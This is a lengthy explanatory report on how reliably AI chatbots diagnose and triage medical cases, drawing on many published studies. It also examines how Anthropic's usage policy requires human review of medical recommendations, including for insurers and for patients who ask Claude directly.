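| GPT-o1 | Yes (5) | No (3) | No (5) | No (5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | No (5) | No (3) |
| Grok 3 | Yes (3) | No (3) | Yes (4) | Yes (3) |
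| OpenEvidence | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | No (5) |

Buntz summarized the result as contradictory advice "up to 40% of the time". That is the worst result on a single case and the highest the test could record, since each case had two possible answers and five runs, so the minority answer could appear at most twice. Claude reached 40% once, on the transfusion case. Across all four cases, 3 of Claude's 20 answers differed from its usual answer to the same case, as did 18 of 120 (15%) for the six models together. Answers chosen by coin toss would average 31%, and Grok 3, with 7 of 20, was no more consistent than that.

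The researchers chose these cases because the guidelines give little direction and doctors disagree, so the test provides little evidence about questions with a clear answer. Other studies found Claude more consistent. *Evaluation of large language models in percutaneous coronary intervention decision-making* found that the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly reproducible on decisions about opening blocked heart arteries.

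Newer models still give inconsistent answers. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer from a South Korean hospital. They asked each model four times per case to choose among five options, such as surgery and chemotherapy. Later answers differed from the first 12.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for the older GPT-4o.

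Repeating the question helped somewhat. The models' first answers matched the specialists' decision in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases, depending on the model. Their most frequent answers matched in 66.3% to 74.5% of cases, but those figures exclude cases where a model's answers tied.

### Why a model that never tires still varies

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one partly at random. So one answer about the transfusion might open with the man's low haemoglobin and another with his weak heart. Because each answer builds on its own opening, the first may end by recommending blood and the second by advising against it.

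Developers can reduce this randomness, but users of the ordinary chat apps in Jo and colleagues' study could not. With GPT-5.2, the app also routed questions to either a faster or a more deliberate version of the model without telling the user.

A model's answers vary more when the decision is close. If a model has a 70% chance of answering "bacterial" and a 30% chance of answering "viral", two separate runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At 95% and 5%, they will disagree less than 10% of the time. A patient who asks once can't tell whether the question is a close one. If she asks several times in new sessions, different answers are a sign that it is.

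Agreement between runs is less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging the pneumonia patient in all five runs, and Landon and colleagues found that it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a 2026 review of cancer studies, reports that the way researchers presented a case to a model affected results as much as their choice of model. Models did better with structured questions and when given the relevant guidelines. They often did worse with loosely written case histories, because they failed to detect that critical information was missing. A worried patient's own account is likely to be loosely written too.

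Doctors vary at least as much from one to another. *The imitation game* compared 21 specialist centres for sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue, with four models that answered each of five cases 21 times. On the first case, agreement between the centres was 14.3%. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, had a median agreement with themselves of 47.6%. The study didn't test whether a specialist would give the same answer twice, which is hard to do fairly because a doctor may remember the case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 21 times on every case, so a patient who asked it repeatedly about the first case would not have learned that the specialists disagreed.

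## How well do AI systems diagnose, alone and in patients' hands?

Anthropic backed its January announcement with test scores as well as Amodei's story. According to Buntz, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.3% on MedAgentBench, which covers routine work in patients' records, and 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench, which covers medical calculations. Neither test requires a diagnosis, though Anthropic argued that detailed simulations of medical tasks are the closest guide to real-world usefulness. Other researchers have tested diagnosis, and in the largest study with members of the public, the models did far better alone than when people used them.

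### The tests Anthropic chose

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a simulated electronic health record (EHR) system, filled with the records of 100 real Stanford patients with their names removed. Two doctors wrote 300 tasks for a model to carry out in it. In one, the model looks up a patient's latest potassium level and orders a supplement if it is low. The task specifies a dose of 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 the level is below 3.5. If the latest reading is 3.1, the model has to work out that the patient needs 40 mEq and send the order in a format the software accepts. Other tasks are simpler, such as recording a blood pressure or finding a patient's record number from a name and date of birth.

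The model gets one attempt at each task and at most eight exchanges with the records system. When Jiang and colleagues published the test, the best model was the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 69.67% of the tasks. It answered 85% of the questions about the records correctly but got only 54% of actions, such as orders, right. Opus 4.5's score of 92.3% is about 277 of the 300 tasks.

The newer model is surely better, but part of the gain may come from the set-up. A second version of *MedAgentBench*, described in *Medmarks* (2026), has clearer instructions, built-in tools for arithmetic and formatting, and a memory that adds advice after each failure. In its note on test conditions, Anthropic mentions tool use and up to 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning, but not which version it ran. The 300 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come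 from ten templates (*PhysicianBench*, 2026).

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced *MedCalc-Bench*, a test covering 55 formulas and scoring systems that doctors use, for example, to estimate kidney function or grade how ill someone is. The model reads a case description, picks out the relevant values and calculates the result. Its answer must be within 5% of the official one for equations, and must match exactly for scores that add up points.

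The test behind the 61.3% score, which seems low for arithmetic, is flawed. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, several of which put wrong answers in the answer key. Because of a misspelling, for example, one calculator gave patients no points for liver disease when it should have.

Krohn-Grimberghe also gave a mid-range model the formula along with each case, and its score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then solved most of the remaining cases, which suggests that a score of about 95% is possible. So the test largely measures whether a model remembers formulas, which doctors look up. Opus 4.5 could run Python code, so it probably lost few points to arithmetic. It would probably have scored much higher than 61.3% if it had been given the formulas.

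In the potassium task, the doctor has already decided what matters and how to respond to it. Daniela Amodei's question was whether her doctors had the right explanation for her illness, which no formula could answer. A model could get full marks on both benchmarks and still be bad at answering questions like hers.

### Tests of diagnostic reasoning

Medical exam questions come a little closer, but Buntz reports that recent models correctly answer more than 95% of those in MedQA, a standard multiple-choice set. Researchers have therefore looked for harder tests.

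One of these, script concordance testing, measures how people change their minds. The candidate reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and chooses how much it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. For example, a pregnant woman has a fever and her doctor suspects a virus. A urine test then shows white blood cells. The candidate must choose whether this makes a virus much less likely, slightly less likely, neither more nor less likely, slightly more likely or much more likely.

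There is no single correct answer. A panel of experts answers the same question, and the candidate's mark depends on how many of them agree with the candidate's answer. Suppose six of ten experts choose "slightly less likely", three choose "much less likely" and one thinks the fact makes no difference. Under the usual scoring method, the most popular answer earns a full mark. "Much less likely" earns half a mark (3/6), "no difference" earns a sixth, and the other two answers, which no expert chose, earn nothing.

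Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues put 750 such questions to ten models. In PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.8%. The comparison group was 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

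The models' main fault was overconfidence. They chose the extreme answers too often and rarely answered that a new fact changed nothing. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. This is worrying in a chatbot that reads patients' records, because a full record contains many irrelevant details.

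Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. According to the University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), some recent improvements to how models reason made the overconfidence worse. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored below GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored higher than both.

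The scoring rewards agreement with experts, so when the experts share a mistake, as in Amodei's story, a model that spots it loses marks. The results are good evidence that these models overreacted to new facts, but weaker evidence about whether a second opinion from them could catch an error that several doctors made.

In *DiagnosisArena*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored models against the final diagnosis instead. They began with 4,175 case reports from ten leading medical journals and removed the passages on treatment and follow-up, which could reveal the diagnosis. Then they discarded every case that any of three AI models solved in either of two attempts. After more checks by AI reviewers and physicians, 1,113 cases in 28 specialties remained.

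The models had to name the disease without a list of options. o3 did best, getting 51.12% right, compared with 31.09% for o1 and 17.79% for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers turned the cases into multiple-choice questions, o1's score nearly doubled to 61.90%, so exam-style tests make models look better than they are at open diagnosis. o3's score doesn't show how often it would misdiagnose an ordinary fever, because journals publish unusual cases and the researchers deliberately removed the easier ones.

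All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their makers have replaced them since. More recently, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others on 29 vignettes, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models were getting better at naming the final diagnosis when they had all the information. They were still weaker at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that a doctor considers at the start, when little information is available.

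### Models against doctors

The strongest evidence for Amodei's argument is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments, mostly on vignettes that earlier researchers had given to doctors.

o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ranked it first for 52%. It chose the right next test in 87.5% of cases. On five vignettes about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, while doctors who could use ordinary reference sources had scored 34%. Its lead on six diagnostic vignettes was smaller, at 97% against 74%, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

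Google's researchers tested their medical model, AMIE, on cases from the same journal. NEJM Clinician reports that on more than 300 of them, AMIE was better than unassisted physicians at listing the correct diagnosis. AMIE had only the history of the illness, while the physicians also had the test results.

Vignettes are tidy because a doctor has already decided what to include, so Brodeur and colleagues also used unedited records from 76 real cases in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two attending physicians read what was known so far and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians marked the lists without being told who had written them, and could almost never work it out. The table shows how often the lists contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

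| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the staff knew least about the patient. Like the models in the Mass General Brigham study, o1 did worse with less information, but the doctors' results fell further. The two studies' results can therefore both be true, even though they seem to conflict.

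This experiment is close to what Daniela Amodei did, since o1 was giving a second opinion from a written record. But the percentages don't show how often o1 was right when only one of them was, which matters to a patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree. At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients correctly and Physician 1 diagnosed 42. Those totals could mean that o1 was right about nine patients the doctor got wrong and wrong about none the doctor got right, or that these numbers were as high as 34 and 25. So when only one of them was right, it was o1 between 58% and 100% of the time. That is a good reason to take the model's answer seriously, though the low end of the range is only slightly better than chance.

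The study has other limits. The two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time. Everyone worked from text, so the doctors could not examine patients or see how distressed they were. On one set of vignettes, o1-preview was not significantly better than attending physicians or residents at identifying dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. That result matters for a story about an infection that might have spread.

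Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and where to send them, which the experiment did not test. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but made a similar point, calling the press release's claim about "emergency room decisions" too optimistic. The researchers had also become more cautious. They titled an earlier version *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) but dropped the word "superhuman" before publication. They want trials in which doctors use the model while treating patients.

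Doctors diagnosed patients much more accurately than AI models did in a study of 120 patients at a lung clinic. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, published in May 2026, compared their initial diagnoses with a reference diagnosis. The doctors matched the reference for 90.8% of the patients, ChatGPT-5.2 for 65.0%, Microsoft Copilot for 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash for 48.3%.

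ChatGPT-5.2 is more recent than o1, so old technology can't explain the gap. A likelier reason is that the clinic's doctors could question and examine their patients, while the models had only a structured summary and a chest X-ray. In Boston, the doctors had to work from the record too. A chatbot may well do better than a doctor working from the same file but worse than one who has met the patient. Daniela Amodei's doctors had presumably met her, so the lung clinic is the better comparison in this respect.

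### What happened when the public used chatbots

In these studies, researchers decided what the model would read, which patients have to do themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this in a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Each scenario included some irrelevant details, as real cases do. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might be involved.

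Participants imagined that they were the patient, decided what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

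The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group was just as good at choosing what to do and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

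Some of the 60-point gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But list length can't explain why they did worse than the control group, whose answers the researchers scored the same way.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with 95% when they worked alone. The researchers examined 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important facts. Seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

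Participants also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the suggestions participants chose, 38.7% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. One participant explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The hospital vignettes showed a similar inconsistency.

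Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while the people using it scored under 20%. When another AI played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. Developers who test a medical chatbot only on exams or simulated patients could miss its main weakness.

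The study ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. They may be better at asking for missing facts, which would help with one of the two problems. But the older models already gave the right answer on their own about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge alone could not have closed much of the gap. The participants were healthy people who earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone who is ill can notice a new symptom and has a stronger reason to keep asking, but may be frightened or in pain.

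### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

A newer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, did badly in a test at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined the service within weeks of its launch. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance to produce 16 versions of each scenario, or 960 in all.

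ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It advised too much urgency in 65% of the nonurgent cases, according to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in one asthma case it listed early signs of respiratory failure and still told the patient to wait.

In some versions, another person played down the patient's symptoms, a variation especially relevant to second opinions. epocrates reports that this made ChatGPT Health much more likely to give less urgent advice (odds ratio 11.7). Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect.

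OpenAI welcomed the research but said the test did not reflect how people use the service, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026). The company had a point, because the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask any questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, looked at how much this mattered. They first found that the 52% came from only four of the 60 scenarios, the ones where D was the sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, giving 64 responses in total, of which 33 were too low. The strokes that ChatGPT Health handled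 correctly did not count towards the figure.

They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work. Instead, they gave the 60 original scenarios to six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each scenario as a patient might put it, keeping the facts the same. The table shows the combined results for the six models.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Urgency too low, four emergencies |
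|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

When the models answered in their own words, their overall scores hardly changed, but their error rate for emergencies tripled. This is the reverse of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. The scoring scale partly explains the increase. Every free-text answer scored as too low told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no letter for that, so these answers were scored as C, which means 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital at once if a certain sign appeared, which a single letter can't express.

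So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots generally miss emergencies, but the errors were still real. Someone on the edge of respiratory failure needs an ambulance, and telling her to "see a doctor today" could delay her care by several hours.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that current chatbots get most emergencies right but still miss some. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November, covers patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 8% of the 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

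A chatbot's stated confidence does not help identify these mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence each time. They also reported high confidence in almost all of their other answers.

### A patient with her own records

Daniela Amodei had several advantages over the people in the Oxford study. She uploaded her own data, so she avoided much of the first problem Bean and colleagues found, which was that users leave out important facts. Her doctors' findings and test results probably gave her more to upload, and as Anthropic's president she knew how to question a chatbot.

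She had less trouble with the second problem too. By her brother's account, Claude gave her one main diagnosis, so she did not have to choose among several suggestions. She also did not have to judge for herself whether it was right, because a test could settle that. The better model was probably not her main advantage, since the episode probably took place by summer 2025, which would put Claude at most about a year ahead of the chatbots in the Oxford study.

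More data does not always lead to better advice, however. When the six models in the retest answered with a letter, all their mistakes on the four emergencies came from the asthma case that described only symptoms, and none from the one that included measurements. But ChatGPT Health, given the basic versions of the same two cases, sent the patient to the emergency department only when the measurements were missing.

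Claude may also have had a harder case than average, because doctors resolve most straightforward infections and she was still looking for an answer after several appointments. If she mentioned her doctors' opinion, that may have swayed Claude too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases, with 16 versions of each. GPT-5.2 told the patient to go to the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the one Anthropic was promoting in January, did so in seven of the asthma versions and nine of the ketoacidosis versions. It was particularly unreliable when someone in the case had played down the symptoms.

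## What guardrails did Anthropic describe, and do they cover a patient who asks Claude directly?

Claude sometimes misjudges a case, so it matters who checks its answer. In January 2026 Anthropic's staff advised customers to review Claude's work. Anthropic also designed Claude to refer people to health professionals. Its usage policy, which is part of its contract with users, required a professional to review some medical output, but Anthropic wrote that requirement mainly for organizations that use Claude to advise other people or make decisions about them. A patient who asks Claude her own question, as Daniela Amodei did, gets the disclaimers and referrals but no reviewer.

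### Advice from Anthropic's staff

"Our guidance is not to just let Claude run open-loop," Kauderer-Abrams said during the demonstration, according to Buntz. An open-loop system acts without checking the result. Kauderer-Abrams was talking about clinical trials, not patients. He didn't want drug companies to let Claude write a trial protocol and deal directly with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He said they should treat Claude's output as a draft, which would still save their clinical teams weeks.

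This advice is easy to follow for a trial protocol, because the company's own specialists, an ethics committee and usually the FDA review the protocol before any patient takes the drug. A chatbot's diagnosis reaches the patient within seconds, which leaves no time for that kind of review.

Kauderer-Abrams also gave a practical reason for the limit: "That's not where the technology is today." He told Fierce Healthcare that Anthropic wanted its models to reach "a superhuman-level" in healthcare, for consumers as well as organizations. That reason for keeping people involved would weaken as the models improved.

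He spoke more directly about the patient's situation in an interview with NBC News, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pushes into healthcare to help patients understand their medical records* (2026). He said that when every detail matters, "you should absolutely still check the information", and that Anthropic was not claiming users could remove people from the process completely. But he also said Claude could help users double-check their doctors' decisions. A patient who does that already doubts her doctor, and he didn't say who should then check Claude.

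### What Anthropic built into Claude

In its January announcement, Anthropic said it had designed Claude to include disclaimers suited to the context, acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to health professionals for personal guidance. These safeguards can apply to a patient at home because they don't depend on anyone else. The announcement doesn't give figures for how often Claude does these things. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on its honesty tests, which it linked to progress in reducing made-up facts, but a model that gets its facts right can still be too confident in a diagnosis.

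A referral doesn't make an answer safe either. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest, the free-text answers that underestimated emergencies still told the patient to get care, but not urgently enough. In Daniela Amodei's case, too, the 48-hour warning mattered more than a general suggestion to get care.

On its product page *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, Anthropic also tells healthcare organizations that they can trace answers to their source and verify them before acting. This works well for an insurance rule, since an employee can open the original and compare the wording. It helps less with a diagnosis, because a link to the lab report can confirm that a patient's white cell count was high, but she would need medical knowledge to judge whether the count suggests a bacterial infection.

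### The usage policy in force in January 2026

Anthropic's usage policy gives users duties as well as advice. The version in force at the launch took effect on 15 September 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the policy's main safeguards for high-risk uses on its page *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*.

The review rule required anyone who used Claude to provide advice, or to make subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", to have a qualified professional in the field review the result before releasing or finalizing it. This rule applied to healthcare decisions, diagnosis and patient care, according to *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare as OpenAI acquires medical data startup*. The disclosure rule required anyone who presented Claude's output directly to individuals to tell them, at least at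 the start of each session, that AI had helped to produce it.

Anthropic had narrowed these rules when it announced that version in August 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) applied the high-risk requirements when a model's output was "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". Anthropic called this a clarification and explained that more companies were now using Claude.

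A startup that offered patients a symptom checker built on Claude was clearly covered, so it needed a clinician to review each diagnosis before the patient saw it. A hospital that gave Claude to its own doctors probably was not covered, because the output went to staff. Even a qualified doctor who reads Claude's answer can miss an error in it. For example, if Claude summarizes a 400-page record and leaves out an allergy, the doctor may never notice, because she reads the summary to avoid reading the record. If the hospital's use was exempt, the policy didn't require anyone to check the summary against the record.

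Insurers' position was less certain. When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, it often sends the refusal to the clinic that asked. Because that is an exchange between two businesses, the insurer could argue that Anthropic's August statement exempted it. But a refusal directly affects a patient, so the review rule seems to cover it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had been clearer, because it expressly applied the rule to "decisions made about an individual".

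Anthropic's prior authorization template left the decision to the insurer, but insurers could adapt the template to their own way of working, so it didn't guarantee that anyone would look closely at Claude's proposal.

### The November 2026 revision

Anthropic published a new version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and the *Usage Policy* (2026) gives 12 November as the effective date. In *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic said most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, reports that the duties for high-risk uses are unchanged, according to Anthropic, and that the new text spells out when they apply.

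For insurers the change looks bigger than that. The full text of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation", and it doesn't repeat the exemption for dealings between businesses. The nearest equivalent is an exclusion for business operations that "do not advise or decide about a specific individual". Refusing to pay for someone's treatment is such a decision, and the policy now names prior authorization. Even if Anthropic always meant to cover such refusals, insurers have lost a plausible argument that it didn't. Cornelißen similarly warns product teams that customers and their own lawyers can now hold them to the explicit wording.

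The medical recommendations on the list are:

- diagnosing a condition, including a mental health condition;
- recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment or medication, including the dose;
- interpreting a person's symptoms or test results to decide how urgent the case is, make a diagnosis, advise on a treatment's risks or side effects, or plan treatment.

The list also includes decisions about access to care, including the order in which patients are seen. This affects the sorting of patients' messages, which Anthropic has advertised since January. If Claude puts a pregnant woman's message about a fever at the bottom of the pile, it has arguably set her priority, and a qualified person should review that before the clinic relies on it. A nurse who reads only the messages marked urgent would miss the mistake, but reading them all promptly would take up much of the time the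 clinic hoped to save.

#### Who reviews, and how

Anthropic now asks for a "qualified person", defined as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. The reviewer also needs a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. So a clinic could not have an experienced but unlicensed administrator approve Claude's diagnoses where diagnosis requires a medical licence. For other work on the list, experience may be enough.

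The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and must "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice to a person who might rely on it or uses it to carry out a decision. A clerk who can only click "accept" doesn't qualify, and an organization can't send out Claude's recommendations and check a sample of them a month later.

However, Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully". It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the patient's record or write down her reasons. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations an hour spends a minute on each, and it's unclear from the text whether that is enough. Even a careful reviewer could miss Claude's mistakes.

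Anthropic sets different rules when Claude controls equipment that can injure people, such as a device that adjusts a patient's drug dose. A qualified person must be able to stop the device at any time, and the device or a separate controller must enforce any safe dose limit, regardless of Claude's output. That limit would still work if the supervisor looked away. The policy has no equivalent safeguard for medical advice, so protection there depends on the reviewer's attention.

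#### Who remains responsible

The qualified person is responsible for whether the final advice or decision is accurate and appropriate. Anthropic gave that responsibility to "your business" in the 2024 policy and another archived version. The new wording places more responsibility on the individual clinician, who may not have chosen the software or decided how many cases she has to review.

Her employer still has duties. Users must put the controls in place, and organizations that build or run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) must ensure that the agents' actions comply. As Cornelißen says, a company can't excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own. In the policy, Anthropic doesn't accept responsibility for the accuracy of a recommendation. The law, not the policy, would determine who has to compensate an injured patient.

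Patients must also be told that AI played a part. The disclosure rule now covers anyone who receives advice based on a high-risk AI recommendation or is the subject of a decision based on one, so an insurer has to tell the patient even if she never sees Claude's output. The insurer doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic.

It is harder to say whether a doctor has to tell her patient that she used Claude, because the policy excludes internal research and analysis that is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". A doctor who asks Claude for ten possible causes of a fever, then examines the patient and makes her own diagnosis, is probably doing research, while one who copies Claude's first suggestion into the record is passing on its recommendation. Many doctors will do something in between, and the patient won't be able to tell how much of the diagnosis came from Claude.

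### A prior authorization request

In this invented example, a surgeon orders 12 sessions of physiotherapy after a knee operation, and the clinic asks the patient's insurer to cover them. Under the November policy, the next step depends on what Claude proposes.

| Claude's proposal | Must a qualified person review it first? |
|---|---|
| Cover all 12 sessions | No, where the law permits |
| Cover eight sessions | Yes |
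| Cover all 12, but only after a month of home exercises | Yes |
| Refuse | Yes |

Anthropic waives review only when the outcome is "wholly favorable to the individual", and it explicitly excludes partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions from the waiver. The waiver also applies only to care that a clinician has ordered, so in this example the surgeon has already judged the treatment worthwhile. The insurer may still have to disclose its use of AI.

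Suppose Claude proposes eight sessions because the notes describe good progress. A qualified reviewer at the insurer reads the notes and sees that the patient is walking better but still can't climb stairs. She can restore the other four sessions before the insurer sends its decision. If the insurer's software sends the decision before a reviewer checks it and leaves the patient to appeal, the insurer has broken the policy, even if a reviewer later agrees with Claude.

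The difference in treatment makes sense because a wrong refusal delays a patient's care, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It also gives insurers a small incentive to approve, since a full approval takes no staff time.

The requirements also don't apply when Claude carries out a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". If the patient's plan pays for at most ten sessions a year, Claude can reduce a request for 12 to ten by arithmetic. The insurer could argue that this needs no review, even though the result is a partial approval. Anthropic doesn't explain how this exclusion interacts with the provision on partial approvals.

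The argument is weaker if the insurer allows extra sessions for patients with complications, because Claude then has to judge whether the notes describe a complication. It is even weaker if the insurer requires only that treatment be medically necessary.

Claude might also propose asking the clinic for more documents. The patient would have to wait, but a request for information isn't clearly a decision about coverage, so an insurer could delay a treatment this way without involving a reviewer.

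### A patient who uploads her own results

A pregnant woman whose doctors have told her she has a virus might upload her test results to the Claude app and ask whether the doctors are right.

The usage policy applies to a patient who asks Claude directly as well as to companies. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force at the January launch, a person who uses the app enters a contract that includes the policy. The November version also names individual app users among those it covers. It is harder to say whether the patient needs a professional to review Claude's answer.

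#### Under the September 2025 version

Most of the wording suggests that the rules didn't cover a patient who asks Claude directly. The review rule applied to people who used Claude "to provide advice", but she is asking for advice. It also required review before "dissemination", which normally means passing something on to others. The disclosure rule makes little sense for her either, because she would have to tell herself that she was using AI.

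Some of the wording suggests that the requirements do cover her. Her choice about antibiotics could count as subjective decision-making that directly affects an individual, namely herself. Anthropic had also said that the requirements applied to consumer-facing output, which includes an answer in a consumer app.

The rule's history favours the narrower reading. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to "integrations", meaning uses of its products and services. But it made "your business" responsible for the result and required disclosure to "your customers or end users", so Anthropic was mainly thinking of companies that show Claude's output to other people. On that reading, a patient in January 2026 could ask Claude for a diagnosis without any professional seeing the answer.

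#### Under the November 2026 version

The newer wording fits her question much better. Claude would be interpreting an individual's test results to provide a diagnosis, which is on the list. She is also "an individual who might rely on it", the kind of person the review is meant to protect.

Two of the exclusions come close to her case. One covers general information, such as how bacterial and viral infections differ, but only if Claude doesn't apply it to her circumstances. The other lets Claude explain a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given her. Claude could therefore tell her, without review, what "viral" means or why her doctors might think the infection is viral. But if she asks whether they are wrong and Claude answers that the infection looks bacterial, it has made an additional diagnosis, which the second exclusion doesn't cover and which would need review.

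Yet nobody could review the answer in time, because it appears on her screen as soon as Claude writes it. Taken literally, the policy would stop her from asking unless she was qualified to review the answer herself. Anthropic probably didn't intend that, because in January it invited subscribers to connect their medical records, and Kauderer-Abrams suggested that they use Claude to double-check their doctors. It more likely meant the rule for people who pass Claude's advice on to someone else, in which case she has no reviewer. The list of exclusions has no sentence about people who ask on their own behalf, though adding one would remove the doubt.

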